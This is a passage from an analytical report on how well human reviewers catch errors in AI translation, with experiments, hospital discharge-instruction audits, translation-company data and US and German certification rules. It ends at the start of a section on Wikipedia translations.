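The highlights based on uncertainty covered every planted error, yet editors left 40% of them uncorrected. Suppose a program highlights a share h of the errors, and an editor corrects a highlighted error with probability a and an unhighlighted one with probability b. Then:

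Share of errors corrected = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Developers usually try to improve h, the program's recall. Here h was already 1, so the editors could have corrected more of the planted errors only if a, which was 0.60, had been higher.

One reason editors ignore highlights is that most seem unnecessary. Editors changed between 20% and 28% of the text that the automatic methods had highlighted. Even with human-made highlights, they changed only 37% of the highlighted text in Italian and 26% in Dutch. These figures somewhat understate the highlights' usefulness, because an editor who corrects the ending of a highlighted word leaves most of its letters unchanged. But several editors complained that the highlights were distracting and often did not mark real mistakes.

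A highlight also does not show the editor what is wrong. In one source text, a study had found no significant differences, but the altered translation left out the negation. A program can't highlight a missing word, only the words around it, and those look fine until the editor checks the English. Three of the six editors without highlights restored the negation, compared with two of the six who had highlights based on uncertainty, even though the program had flagged the error.

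Van Tellingen and colleagues tried to give editors more to work with. In one condition, a language model's suggested correction appeared when the editor moved the mouse over a highlight. All eight translators worked under every condition, so differences between people could not distort the results as easily:

| Condition | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.5% |
| Highlights from XCOMET | 90.6% |
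| Highlights on words a language model would change | 90.6% |
| The same highlights with suggested corrections | 84.4% |

This is a best case, because every planted error was highlighted. XCOMET had found only 11 of the 16, and the researchers marked the others by hand. If editors corrected unhighlighted errors as often as they did without any highlights, the formula with h at 11/16 gives about 82%, still a substantial improvement over 62.5%. The figure could be lower if editors came to rely on the highlights and read the rest less carefully.

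The editors in this study may have responded to highlights more often because they had much less to read. They edited eight short texts, while the editors in Sarti and colleagues' main task edited almost 7,000 words. Some of the errors in the longer task were also obscure, such as a wrong acronym in a medical abstract.

Neither speed nor overall quality improved in the follow-up. As in Ki and colleagues' experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to which aid worked. Five of the eight translators felt that plain highlights had made no difference to the errors they noticed. Seven said the suggested corrections had helped, although they had corrected slightly fewer planted errors with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

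### Starting from errors the machine has marked

Hints can also help people whose task is to list errors rather than correct them. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had a GPT-4-based program mark likely errors in German translations before professional translators saw them. The translators could delete, change or add marks, and then scored each segment, as in ordinary ESA. They ended up with an average of 1.6 marked errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for translators who started from unmarked text.

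The program alone had marked almost the same number, 1.5 errors per segment. That would happen if the program was usually right, but also if the translators simply accepted its marks. The tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without proper checking is called automation bias. It can lead an annotator to confirm a mark on correct text or miss an error because the machine did not mark it.

Zouhar and colleagues tested in several ways whether annotators relied too much on the program. They first checked whether annotators made fewer changes to the marks as they went on, which would suggest growing complacency. The number of changes did not fall, but some annotators may still have relied too much on the program from the start.

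The researchers also damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. In one example, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended in nonsense about squirrels. Annotators who worked with the program marked 71% of these errors, compared with 56% for those who worked alone, so the program's marks had not stopped them from reading the rest of the sentence. But annotators with the program scored the damaged version below the intact one less often, in 76% of cases compared with 86% without it. Such nonsense is also much easier to notice than a wrong dose in an otherwise fluent sentence.

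This test covers errors that the machine fails to mark, but not correct text that it marks as wrong. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) tested how reviewers handle such false marks. Professional translators revised existing MQM annotations without being told whether a person or a program had made them. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added fake major-error marks to words that none of three earlier annotators had marked.

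On average, the translators left 13% of the fake marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, but one translator kept 79%. Automation bias was therefore strong in a few people rather than moderate in everyone, and a company that relies on a single reviewer could end up with one of those few. The fake marks covered one or two random words, so more plausible ones would probably have fooled more people.

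Riley and colleagues also compared the revised annotations with those of other people who had never seen the program's marks. If annotators were merely copying the program's mistakes, starting from its marks should not bring their annotations closer to those of the other group. In one comparison, starting from the marks raised the F1 for marked text from 0.33 to 0.38 for Chinese to English and from 0.37 to 0.43 for English to German. In another, the gains were 0 and 0.02. The marks seem to help people find real errors, but the improvement is modest.

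The number of marks is a much less reliable sign. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, the program marked about three times as many errors as people working alone. In Riley and colleagues' study, people marked 2.7 times as many as the programs, even though one of the two programs was the same one used in Zouhar's study and both studies used translations from WMT's 2023 competition. The people in Riley's study regularly did detailed MQM annotation and evidently looked for more errors.

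Annotators who started from the program's marks saved little time in either study. Zouhar and colleagues' annotators took 52 seconds per segment instead of 58, and Riley and colleagues' took between 2% and 12% less time. The 24% lower cost that Zouhar and colleagues report comes from also having people skip segments where the program finds no errors. In their data, skipping these segments would have changed the order of only one pair of translation systems.

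Skipping segments would be riskier for someone who has to approve a text. When annotators checked segments that the program had left unmarked, they marked at least one error in about 12% of them. The rest may also have contained errors that annotators missed because they trusted the absence of marks.

### Fluency, time and pay

In ordinary post-editing, the machine's suggestion is the translation itself, which may be more persuasive when it reads well. In *BlAInded by Fluency*, Scourneau and De Faria Pires (2026) had GPT-5 translate a British newspaper editorial into French twice. They prompted it once for just a translation and once for a translation with varied vocabulary and natural French sentences. Twelve master's students in translation each edited one of the two versions, and two experienced translators judged the results.

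| Translation | Errors before editing | Errors left untouched | Errors successfully corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31 | 49% | 31% |
| More idiomatic | 24 | 71% | 15% |

The idiomatic translation started with seven fewer errors than the plain one, but after editing it had about 17 untouched errors, compared with 15 in the plain one. One sentence in the original described a war that had horrified European populations. In the idiomatic translation, the war had shocked public opinion, and three of the six students did not restore the missing word "European". A freely reworded translation is harder to compare with the original phrase by phrase, because the reader has to decide whether each change matters.

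The study used a single text and only six students per version, so the students who received the idiomatic version may simply have been less careful. If the effect is real, Sarti and colleagues' results may be too optimistic for current systems, because the translation model they used was older and less fluent than GPT-5. Better models would make fewer errors, but a reviewer might catch a smaller share of them.

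None of these experiments varied the time limit or the pay, so they cannot show how much either matters. Reviewers missed errors even under good conditions. Van Tellingen and colleagues set no time limit and paid at the higher end of standard Dutch rates, and their translators missed more than a third of the planted errors without hints. The students who edited the editorial had 110 minutes for 594 words.

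Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between how fast an editor worked and how much the translation improved. The editors chose their own pace, so this result doesn't show that deadlines are harmless. Experience may let some editors work quickly, but a slower editor who is forced to hurry has to skip something. In the study by Popov and colleagues, the slower annotators found more errors, but they also had different training and instructions.

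Zouhar and colleagues point out that annotators often have a financial incentive to finish quickly. A translator paid by the word earns more per hour by accepting a fluent sentence than by checking it, and faces no immediate penalty if the translation is wrong.

### What a second reviewer adds

Riley and colleagues' experiment also gives a measure of what a second person contributes. Some translators revised their own earlier annotations, some revised another person's, and some revised a program's. The table shows the results for the two language pairs, as percentages of the original number of marks:

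| Change | Own marks | Another person's marks | A program's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% | 25–29% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% | 23–28% |
| New marks added | 30–41% | 55–59% | 174–202% |

A second person increased the number of marked errors by more than half. But people also found many new errors when they reread translations they had already annotated themselves, so much of the benefit comes from rereading the translation rather than from having a different person do it.

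These figures give a second estimate of the share of errors one person finds. If each annotator independently finds a share r, the second adds r(1 − r) to the first person's r, a relative increase of 1 − r. An increase of 55% to 59% means r is between 0.41 and 0.45, close to the earlier estimate of 45% for major errors. However, seeing the first person's marks may have affected what the second one noticed.

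The marks added during revision could be wrong, so Riley and colleagues checked whether revised annotations agreed better with those of people who had not taken part in the revision. Agreement improved slightly. For Chinese to English, a second person's revision raised the F1 by 0.03 to 0.04, and a second look by the original annotator raised it by about 0.02. For English to German, a second person's revision raised it by between almost nothing and 0.04.

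Two reviewers may also miss the same errors. Sarti and colleagues' results for each planted error can be used to estimate how often this happens. The six editors who worked without highlights all corrected one particular error, but they all missed the same three of the four wrong acronyms. A randomly chosen pair of these editors would have caught about 60% of the planted errors on average, compared with 68% if their misses had been independent.

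That corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.3, which makes two reviewers worth about 1.5 independent ones. The estimate is rough because it uses only 13 errors and combines editors of two languages. Still, it suggests that when the first translator did not know the acronyms in a medical text, a second translator with the same background is not the best choice. A bilingual doctor or pharmacist might add more, since the subject experts in Minder and colleagues' study left about half as many of the machine's errors untouched as the translation group did.

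## Audits of AI translation in hospitals and translation companies

In most of those experiments, the researchers decided how many errors to plant. Their results show what share of errors a reviewer catches, but not how many errors a real translation contains. An audit provides that figure. Professionals score translations of documents that an organisation has actually used, and count the errors. Combining the two figures gives an estimate of what gets through:

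Errors that reach the reader = errors in the draft × share the reviewer misses

### Discharge instructions in four languages

Martos and colleagues audited 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. They had a professional translation company and an AI tool each translate the instructions into Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

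The tool was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a system built specifically for translation, so the results do not describe large language models. The hospital had also tried a language model, but its language staff preferred Azure's translations in a small test, and its informatics leaders worried that a language model would invent content. The researchers also trained Azure on the hospital's own translated documents. This improved only the Vietnamese translations, so they used the standard version for Spanish and Chinese. Microsoft did not offer custom training for Somali.

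The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. For each language, two translators who had not produced any of the translations each scored about half of the sections, without knowing which versions came from the AI. The same person scored both versions of an instruction, so a scorer's strictness applied to both.

Scorers rated the effect of errors on care from 1 (harms the patient) to 5 (no effect), and the researchers counted anything from 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. One translation that got a 1 told families to check the position of the "test tube", instead of the feeding tube, before each feeding. A translation that turned "lethargy" into "excessive sleeping" got a 4, so it did not count. These are the shares with at least one clinically impactful error:

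| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole documents, AI | Whole documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

How much checking the AI translations needed depended heavily on the language. To match the professional error rate, a reviewer would have had to fix 62% of the faulty sections in Chinese, 67% in Vietnamese and 86% in Somali. In experiments by Sarti, van Tellingen and their colleagues, professionals working without hints corrected only about half of the serious errors. At that rate, the reviewed AI translations would still have had more faulty sections than the professional ones in all three languages. The Somali errors may have been easier to notice, though, since the AI's Somali averaged only 2.1 out of 5 for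 fluency. In Spanish, a reviewer who caught half of the errors would have left fewer faulty sections than the professional translation contained.

The professional translations also had harmful errors, in more than half of the Chinese documents. Only one person scored each section, and another scorer would probably have marked somewhat different errors. But a hospital that insists on error-free AI translation is probably setting a higher standard than its current translation company meets.

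Patients receive whole documents, so the document figures matter more to them than the section figures. The AI and the professionals each produced 10 faulty sections in Spanish, but the AI's were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. With only 34 documents, this difference could be due to chance.

The scorers may have recognised some of the AI translations, which were less fluent than the professional ones in every language. Different people scored each language, so comparing AI with professional work within a language is more reliable than comparing languages, such as Vietnamese and Chinese.

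### Other hospitals and other systems

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), a conference abstract, reported much better results for Chinese. Google Translate, ChatGPT-4o and professional medical interpreters translated 53 randomly selected instructions, including their original spelling mistakes, into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Other interpreters scored the translations without knowing who or what had produced them. In Chinese, both AI systems came within half a point of the professionals on all four five-point scales, even after allowing for chance. The researchers found no significant difference in how often the three methods produced clinically significant errors.

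Martos and colleagues allowed a gap of only 0.2 points, but the looser limit does not explain the disagreement, because their tool's Chinese translations scored between 0.49 and 0.95 points below the professionals'. The AI systems were different, and so were the people they were compared with. Medical interpreters mainly work with speech, whereas the Seattle hospital used professional translators. Scorers in the emergency department study also often mistook machine translations for professional ones, so any prejudice against AI had less effect there.

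Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. At least 90% of the sentences were accurate in Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, report about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate. If one sentence in ten is inaccurate, most ten-sentence instructions probably contain at least one inaccuracy. But Kong and colleagues found potential for clinical harm in at most 6% of cases, so most inaccuracies probably did not matter clinically.

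Wu and colleagues tested the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate from September 2024. An emergency physician wrote four short instructions based on real ones, and one medical translator per language scored the Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese versions. Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful translations of two instructions in Albanian and one in Portuguese, but none in Vietnamese. ChatGPT-4 produced none in any language.

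None of ChatGPT-4's translations were judged harmful, but there were only 12. Even if 22% of its translations were harmful, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in a sample that small. The good Vietnamese result could mean that the systems did well or that the translator was lenient. It is hard to tell which, because the translator wrote no specific comments and there was no professional translation for comparison.

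The same doubt applies to the best result in Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), two physicians and two medical interpreters scored Claude Sonnet 3.5's translations of 100 randomly chosen instructions from a Boston hospital. One reviewer objected to the term for "concussion" in one translation, and the researchers then accepted it as a regional variant. The Seattle scorers found clinically impactful errors in 24% of the AI's Spanish documents. Claude may be the better translator, but the Boston sample included no professional translations to show how strict the reviewers were.

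The evidence is most consistent for Spanish. The review *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare* (Briva-Iglesias, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o's Spanish translations of pediatric instructions were comparable to professional ones.

### Scoring the same text before and after review

An audit of raw AI output can't show how many of its errors a reviewer would have caught. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, came closer to measuring this by having people score AI translations with and without human review. In December 2024, ChatGPT-4o translated 20 texts from a children's hospital into six languages. Professional linguists edited the AI translations, and other linguists from the same company translated the original texts from scratch. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers then rated all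 three versions without knowing which was which.

In Armenian, the unedited drafts averaged 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professional translations. Editing raised the drafts to 3.9. In Bengali, the unedited drafts averaged 3.6 and the professional translations 3.5. The edited versions matched or beat the professional ones for overall quality in all six languages, and took an average of 7 minutes per text instead of 17.

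Editing took longest in Armenian, at 11.2 minutes per text, as expected with such poor drafts. But it took only 3.9 minutes in Somali, where ChatGPT-4o also did badly, compared with 9.0 in Spanish, where it did well. The edited Somali texts scored lower than the professional translations for completeness and fluency, though not for overall quality. Perhaps the Somali linguists edited too quickly, but individual working habits could also explain the times.

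These are average ratings, not error counts, so a text with one wrong dose could still score well. The raters also agreed only moderately in five of the six languages. The results show that editing made poor drafts much better, but they don't show what share of the dangerous errors it removed.

### Newer models

Most of the systems in these audits date from 2024, and translation has improved since. The closest thing to a hospital audit of newer models is *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (Alarifi, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In February 2026, the researchers had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini translate five breast imaging reports into Arabic that patients could understand. Fifty radiologists rated the translations without knowing which model had produced them. Gemini averaged 3.7 out of 5, DeepSeek 3.5 and GPT-5 3.0.

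None of the 15 translations made the dangerous error of confusing the left breast with the right. The ratings are weaker evidence of safety. Radiologists who rated a model highly on one of the eight scales tended to rate it highly on all of them, so even the safety scores mostly reflect a general impression. The models also had to simplify the reports, so a radiologist might dislike an accurate translation because of how it was simplified.

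Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, used only automatic scores to test GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 public documents about vaccines and cancer. Each model translated the documents into eight languages and back, and a program scored how similar in meaning the result was to the original, on a scale up to 1. The average scores for Tagalog and Haitian Creole were about 0.95, the same as for Spanish.

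This might mean that newer models have closed the gap between languages, but the measure is a poor substitute for an audit. Professional translations scored only 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, while Claude's own translations scored 0.99. Claude may have translated better than the professionals, or the measure may favor wording that is easy to translate back. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such scores may miss an invented dose or a reversed instruction, and that their data don't justify relaxing human review.

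### AI post-editing in a translation company

Translation companies now also use language models to revise drafts. In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) evaluated such a system at Welocalize, the translation company they work for, so they had an interest in a good result. They do not name the language model.

They ran automatic metrics on 71,262 segments of clients' texts, translated from English into ten languages. Sixty professional translators then marked errors in a sample of 6,618 segments and ranked five versions of each, without knowing which system had produced them. In the table, severe errors are those that the translators marked as major or critical:

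| System | Ranked first | Share of all severe errors | Severe errors per segment, marketing | Severe errors per segment, medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model revising Google Translate | 57% | 13.7% | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Language model revising the company's usual drafts | 47% | 21.7% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Google Translate alone | 44% | 20.1% | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Language model translating directly | 41% | 19.7% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
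| DeepL alone | 38% | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Google's translations had about a third fewer severe errors after the language model revised them. The model had style guides and examples of earlier human translations, which Google Translate lacked. But when the model translated from scratch with the same material, it made nearly as many severe errors as Google, so the material alone doesn't explain the improvement. Starting from another system's draft seems to have helped. That fits the Pali studies, in which most major errors appeared in only one model's translation.

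Translators ranked both versions of Nunziatini and Speroni's system above Google Translate, but they marked about 8% more severe errors in the version that reflects the company's normal practice than in Google's unrevised output. Nunziatini and Speroni still write that both versions consistently outperformed the ordinary translation programs.

The drafts may be the reason. Companies keep earlier human translations in a database called a translation memory. If a new sentence is similar to a stored one, the system retrieves the old translation as a draft for the model to adapt. These near matches made up 19% of the segments but had 33% of the severe errors. For example, the new sentence might be "Replace the filter every 3 months", while the stored translation says "every 6 months". Because the draft is fluent and was correct for the earlier sentence, the model may leave the number unchanged.

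The automatic metrics did not reveal this problem. On these metrics, the company's usual version needed the least editing to match the human reference, about half as much as Google Translate's output. But 36% of the usual version's segments were exact matches from the translation memory, which the language model left unchanged. These segments were approved human translations, so they tended to resemble the human reference, which probably improved the version's scores.

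Error rates depended on the type of text as well as the system. Even the best version averaged 0.22 severe errors per segment in texts about medical devices, compared with 0.06 in marketing texts. Specialists judged the medical texts and other translators judged the rest, so stricter scoring may account for part of the difference. A company that based its level of checking on its average error rate would still check the medical texts too little.

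### From errors to patients

The Seattle scorers estimated how an error might affect care, but the AI translations they scored were made for the study and never reached families, so the study did not show how families would act on the errors. A parent who reads about a "test tube" may remember the nurse pointing to the feeding tube and do the right thing, while another parent may follow a wrong dose exactly.

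*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026), a conference abstract, describes a pilot in which 43 emergency patients received AI translations from Claude Sonnet 3.5. US rules require human review of machine translations when accuracy is essential, but the Spanish-speaking physician in this pilot had up to 24 hours to review them, so a patient could have gone home before the review. The physician found one clinically significant error, an ambiguous translation of "driving" as "conducción". That is an error rate of 2.3%, but with so few patients the true rate could be as high as about 12%.

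The researchers also interviewed 30 of these patients and 13 others who had received only the hospital's usual instructions. The patients with translations did not understand their diagnosis, prescriptions or most other topics significantly better. They did understand better when to return to the hospital, but their median score was still low, at 2 out of 4 compared with 1 for the other group. The comparison is weak because the groups were small and the researchers had not assigned patients to them at random. But it measures patients' understanding, which a count of translation errors cannot. Briva-Iglesias criticises evaluations in this field for neglecting whether patients understand a text and act on it correctly.

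## Who signs a translation and who answers for it

In the pilot with 43 emergency patients, a physician read each AI translation because US rules require human review. The physician's approval recorded that someone had looked at the text but did not settle who would compensate a patient for a mistake. A sign-off can serve three separate purposes: to record that a check took place, to vouch for the reviewer's competence, and to establish who is liable if the translation is wrong.

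Checking a translation, being competent to judge it and accepting liability for it are separate, and a person may offer only one of them. Most of the pharmacists in Reuters' report on drug labels were not fluent in Spanish, so their initials on a Spanish label would have recorded a check by someone who could not judge the directions. A qualified translator who signs a page unread is competent but has checked nothing. A pharmacy owner who knows no Spanish and checks nothing can still promise to pay for any harm.

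Signing a translation and accepting liability for it do not make it correct. The professionals in Sarti and colleagues' experiment read the translations in good faith and still missed more than half of the planted errors. Liability can give the signer a reason to take care, but this improves the translation only if the signer has the skill and time to find errors and the freedom to refuse to sign.

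### The US health rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health reform law of 2010, forbids discrimination in health care. The National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, explains that the regulation under it covers virtually every organisation in the health care system. One paragraph, 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3), deals with machine translation. A qualified human translator must review the machine's output in three situations, which appear in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online copy of the rule:

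- The text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source text contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of them is enough. A discharge sheet that gives the dose of a blood thinner probably meets all three, while a notice of cafeteria hours probably meets none.

The rule therefore allows AI drafts if a qualified person checks them, but it does not require a signature, a record of what the reviewer changed or a minimum review time. *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a non-binding letter from the Department of Health and Human Services, sets out who counts as qualified. The translator must have demonstrated proficiency in writing and understanding both languages, translate accurately and impartially, and follow professional ethics. Employees who merely describe themselves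 as bilingual do not qualify.

Under that paragraph, a qualified translator who skims 20 pages in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them. But the hospital has a separate duty to provide accurate and timely language services, so a careless review doesn't protect it if the translation is wrong. Both duties fall on the hospital. The translator may have obligations to the hospital under their contract, but the rule does not make the translator answerable to the patient.

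In an emergency, a qualified translator can check a machine translation after it has been used, but must do so as soon as practicable. HHS gives the example of an emergency medical technician who has no interpreter and uses machine translation to talk to a patient. If the later check finds a wrong dose, someone can call the patient to correct it, but the patient may already have taken some doses. For texts that need no review, the letter advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The warning gives patients a reason to ask questions but doesn't help them find the errors.

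HHS required review because it considered machine translation too inaccurate. *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'*, an article in the translation-industry publication Slator, quotes the department's conclusion that all the studies it had reviewed found error rates "unacceptable for actual deployment in health settings". The department finalised the rule in April 2024, before most of the audits of language models. The rule treats all languages alike, although those audits give much less reason for concern about Spanish than about Somali.

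The paragraph on machine translation was still in the regulation on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a federal court had struck down other parts of the 2024 rule, but only those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national-origin discrimination, which are the legal basis for language services.

A second change came in July 2026, when HHS (2026) ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, an older civil rights law that applies to recipients of federal money. LeadingAge, which represents providers of care for older people, explains that the department's Title VI regulation previously covered practices with a discriminatory effect as well as those with a discriminatory purpose. The change did not remove the duty to have machine translations reviewed, because that duty is in a different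 regulation and does not depend on proof of discriminatory effect or purpose. It is unclear whether the department will enforce the duty as actively as before.

### Certificates, sworn translators and industry standards

Anyone who files a foreign-language document with the US immigration service must attach a full English translation. Under 8 CFR 103.2(b)(3), the translator must certify that the translation is complete and accurate, and that he or she is competent to translate from that language into English. This is nearly the reverse of the health rule, because it requires a written statement but accepts the translator's own word on competence. The translator needs no licence or examination, so a bilingual friend can sign.

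The immigration rule does not mention machine translation. Someone who knows both languages and corrects an AI draft line by line could probably sign the certificate truthfully, but a helper who reads only English and pastes a birth certificate into a chatbot could not. The certificate lets the government prosecute a translator who deliberately lies, but if a translator honestly misreads a date, the applicant's case suffers.

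Germany checks translators' competence before they sign. Its federal states authorise individual translators, often called sworn translators, and section 142(3) of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a court order a translation from one of them. If the translator certifies that the translation is correct and complete, the court presumes that it is unless someone proves otherwise. For example, if the certified translation of a contract gives a tenant 3 days to pay and the original gives 30, the tenant has to prove the mistake.

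The German provision does not regulate how the translator produces a first draft or require a log of the review. A sworn translator who starts from an AI draft signs the same certificate as one who translates from scratch, and that certificate covers the whole translation.

Translation companies also follow international standards. The International Federation of Translators' *Position and Discussion Papers* explain that no law requires them to, but a growing number of clients do. The 2015 edition of ISO 17100 requires translators to check their own work and a second person to compare the whole translation with the source text. Both people need a relevant qualification or several years of experience. The standard excludes machine translation followed by post-editing, which is covered by ISO 18587, published in 2017. That standard requires a competent person to edit the machine's output until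 it is comparable to a human translation, but it does not require a second person to revise the result.

A company can therefore follow the standards while assigning two people to a human translation but only one to a machine translation. The second person matters because two editors usually catch more errors than one, even if they miss some of the same ones.

| Rule | AI drafts | Evidence of a check | Evidence of competence | Who answers for errors |
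|---|---|---|---|---|
| US health rule | Allowed, with human review in three situations | No particular form | Demonstrated proficiency | The health care organisation |
| US immigration rule | No provision | Translator's certificate | Translator's own statement | The signer, for a deliberate falsehood |
| German court translations | No provision | Translator's certificate | Authorisation by a state | The translator |
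| ISO 17100 (2015) | Outside the standard | Revision by a second person | Qualification or experience | Depends on the contract |
| ISO 18587 (2017) | Allowed, with full post-editing | Post-editing by one person | Qualification or experience | Depends on the contract |

None of these rules requires a report of how many errors the reviewer found or was likely to miss, and a certificate doesn't show how long the translator spent on the page.

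### What translators' associations recommend

In its December 2023 position statement, the American Translators Association accepts automated translation for some urgent, low-stakes tasks, such as getting the gist of a menu, but regards language experts as essential when the stakes are high, as when a patient faces a critical medical decision. It also wants people to know when a translation comes from AI and what could be wrong with it. It goes further than the health rule by recommending that expert translators or interpreters take part whenever anyone uses AI tools for language work, and that they help decide whether the tools are suitable at all.

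In August 2024, the International Federation of Translators, which represents national associations, firmly opposed replacing human interpreters with "unsupervised, unrevised" machine interpreting and translation. Its 2025 *FIT Position Paper on Machine Translation in the Age of AI* counts a chatbot prompted to translate as machine translation, so the federation's advice still applies when a company replaces Google Translate with a language model.

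In Australia, NAATI, which certifies translators and interpreters, published a statement in March 2025 on the benefits of AI, the risks of using it without supervision and the role of the human practitioner. AUSIT, the country's professional association, built on it that November with a 45-page statement for practitioners and their clients.

These organisations know the work well, but they have an interest in the answer because their members earn money from translation and review. The experiments and audits support their main point by showing that unreviewed output can contain dangerous errors, but give less support to the idea that a professional's involvement is enough. The American association's statement does not address how long a reviewer needs, or what clients should do about the errors that professionals miss.

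### When review delays a translation

The main argument against mandatory review is that it can leave people with no translation. More than 25.7 million people in the United States have limited English, according to Chu, Meng and Vargas (2025), three members of Congress who wrote to the government in defence of language services. A hospital at night may have no qualified translator for a patient's language. If review is mandatory, the patient may go home with instructions only in English.

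Suppose a hospital has 1,000 such patients and 6% of its AI translations contain a harmful error. If it hands out all the translations unreviewed, 60 patients get a harmful one. If it insists on review but has translators for only 400 patients, and they catch half of the harmful errors, 12 patients get a harmful translation and 600 get only English. If each harmful translation harms one patient, review does more harm than good when more than 48 of those 600 patients (8%) come to harm because they can't read their instructions.

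The answer depends heavily on the language. Martos and colleagues found clinically impactful errors in 24% of the AI's Spanish documents, which would raise the threshold from 8% to 32%. They found such errors in 97% of the Somali documents, so for Somali, requiring review would be better even if all 600 came to harm. These thresholds are too high, because many patients who receive a faulty translation will not act on the error. The harm from having no translation is also uncertain. The closest evidence is the emergency pilot, in which patients with AI translations had a somewhat better understanding of when to return to the hospital.

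A patient who receives the sheet only in English may also translate it with a phone app. The rule then only moves the unreviewed translation outside the hospital, where nobody will check it later.

The US government has made a related argument about cost. In March 2025, President Trump made English the country's official language and revoked a 2000 order requiring federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English, according to Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*. That July, the Department of Justice suspended the government's website on language access in a memo to all federal agencies, *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025). The department encouraged agencies to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, and to save money with AI and machine translation, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law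 Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*.

A commentary in FedScoop points out that the memo calls for "responsible use" of these technologies but does not explain what that means, and argues that agencies should evaluate machine translation separately for each use. beSpacific's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* quotes an earlier, more specific guide from another part of the federal government, which tells agencies not to rely solely on automatic translation: "All translations should be checked by a competent human translator." An agency could follow both the memo and the guide by using AI for drafts and people for review, but it would then save less money.

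The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* explains that the order and memo apply only to federal agencies. They do not change the duties of state health departments and others that receive federal money. The health rule also still covers health programmes that the federal government runs itself. The memo leaves agencies much more freedom in other federal services, such as sending letters about tax refunds.

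A hospital can avoid some delays by having a translator review its most common instructions in advance, so that a nurse only has to choose the right sheet. This doesn't work for sentences a doctor writes about one patient, but it leaves translators more time to review those.

### Translations that nobody signed

*The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a post on an interpreter's blog, describes two American court cases in which police relied on a translation that nobody had checked. In one, a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate in 2017 to ask a driver who spoke little English whether he could search the car. The Spanish version, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I find the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court ruled in 2018 that the driver had not clearly consented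 and excluded the drugs as evidence.

In the second case, from Pennsylvania in 2018, Google Translate turned part of a driver's answer into a sentence about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper did not use the professionally translated consent forms in his vehicle. An appeals court upheld the exclusion of the evidence in 2021.

The police who had relied on the bad translation bore the consequences, because there was no translator to blame. That gives police departments a good reason to use the printed forms. But both rulings were about whether a suspect had understood a question, so they do not settle whether a patient could win damages from a hospital, a software company or a translator who had signed the translation.

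A mistranslation can also harm someone who had no say in how the translation was used. rpstranslations describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in 2017 after Facebook's software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. Facebook apologised, but the man had already spent hours in custody.

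### False citations on Wikipedia

A dispute on Wikipedia in early 2026 shows how a large project can assign responsibility for AI translations without courts or licences. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles, mostly with AI. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports in *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026) that 80 translators had published 10,000 articles in three years. Each translator is supposed to review the AI draft in full, check the facts and citations, and publish the article under their own account name, which serves as a signature.

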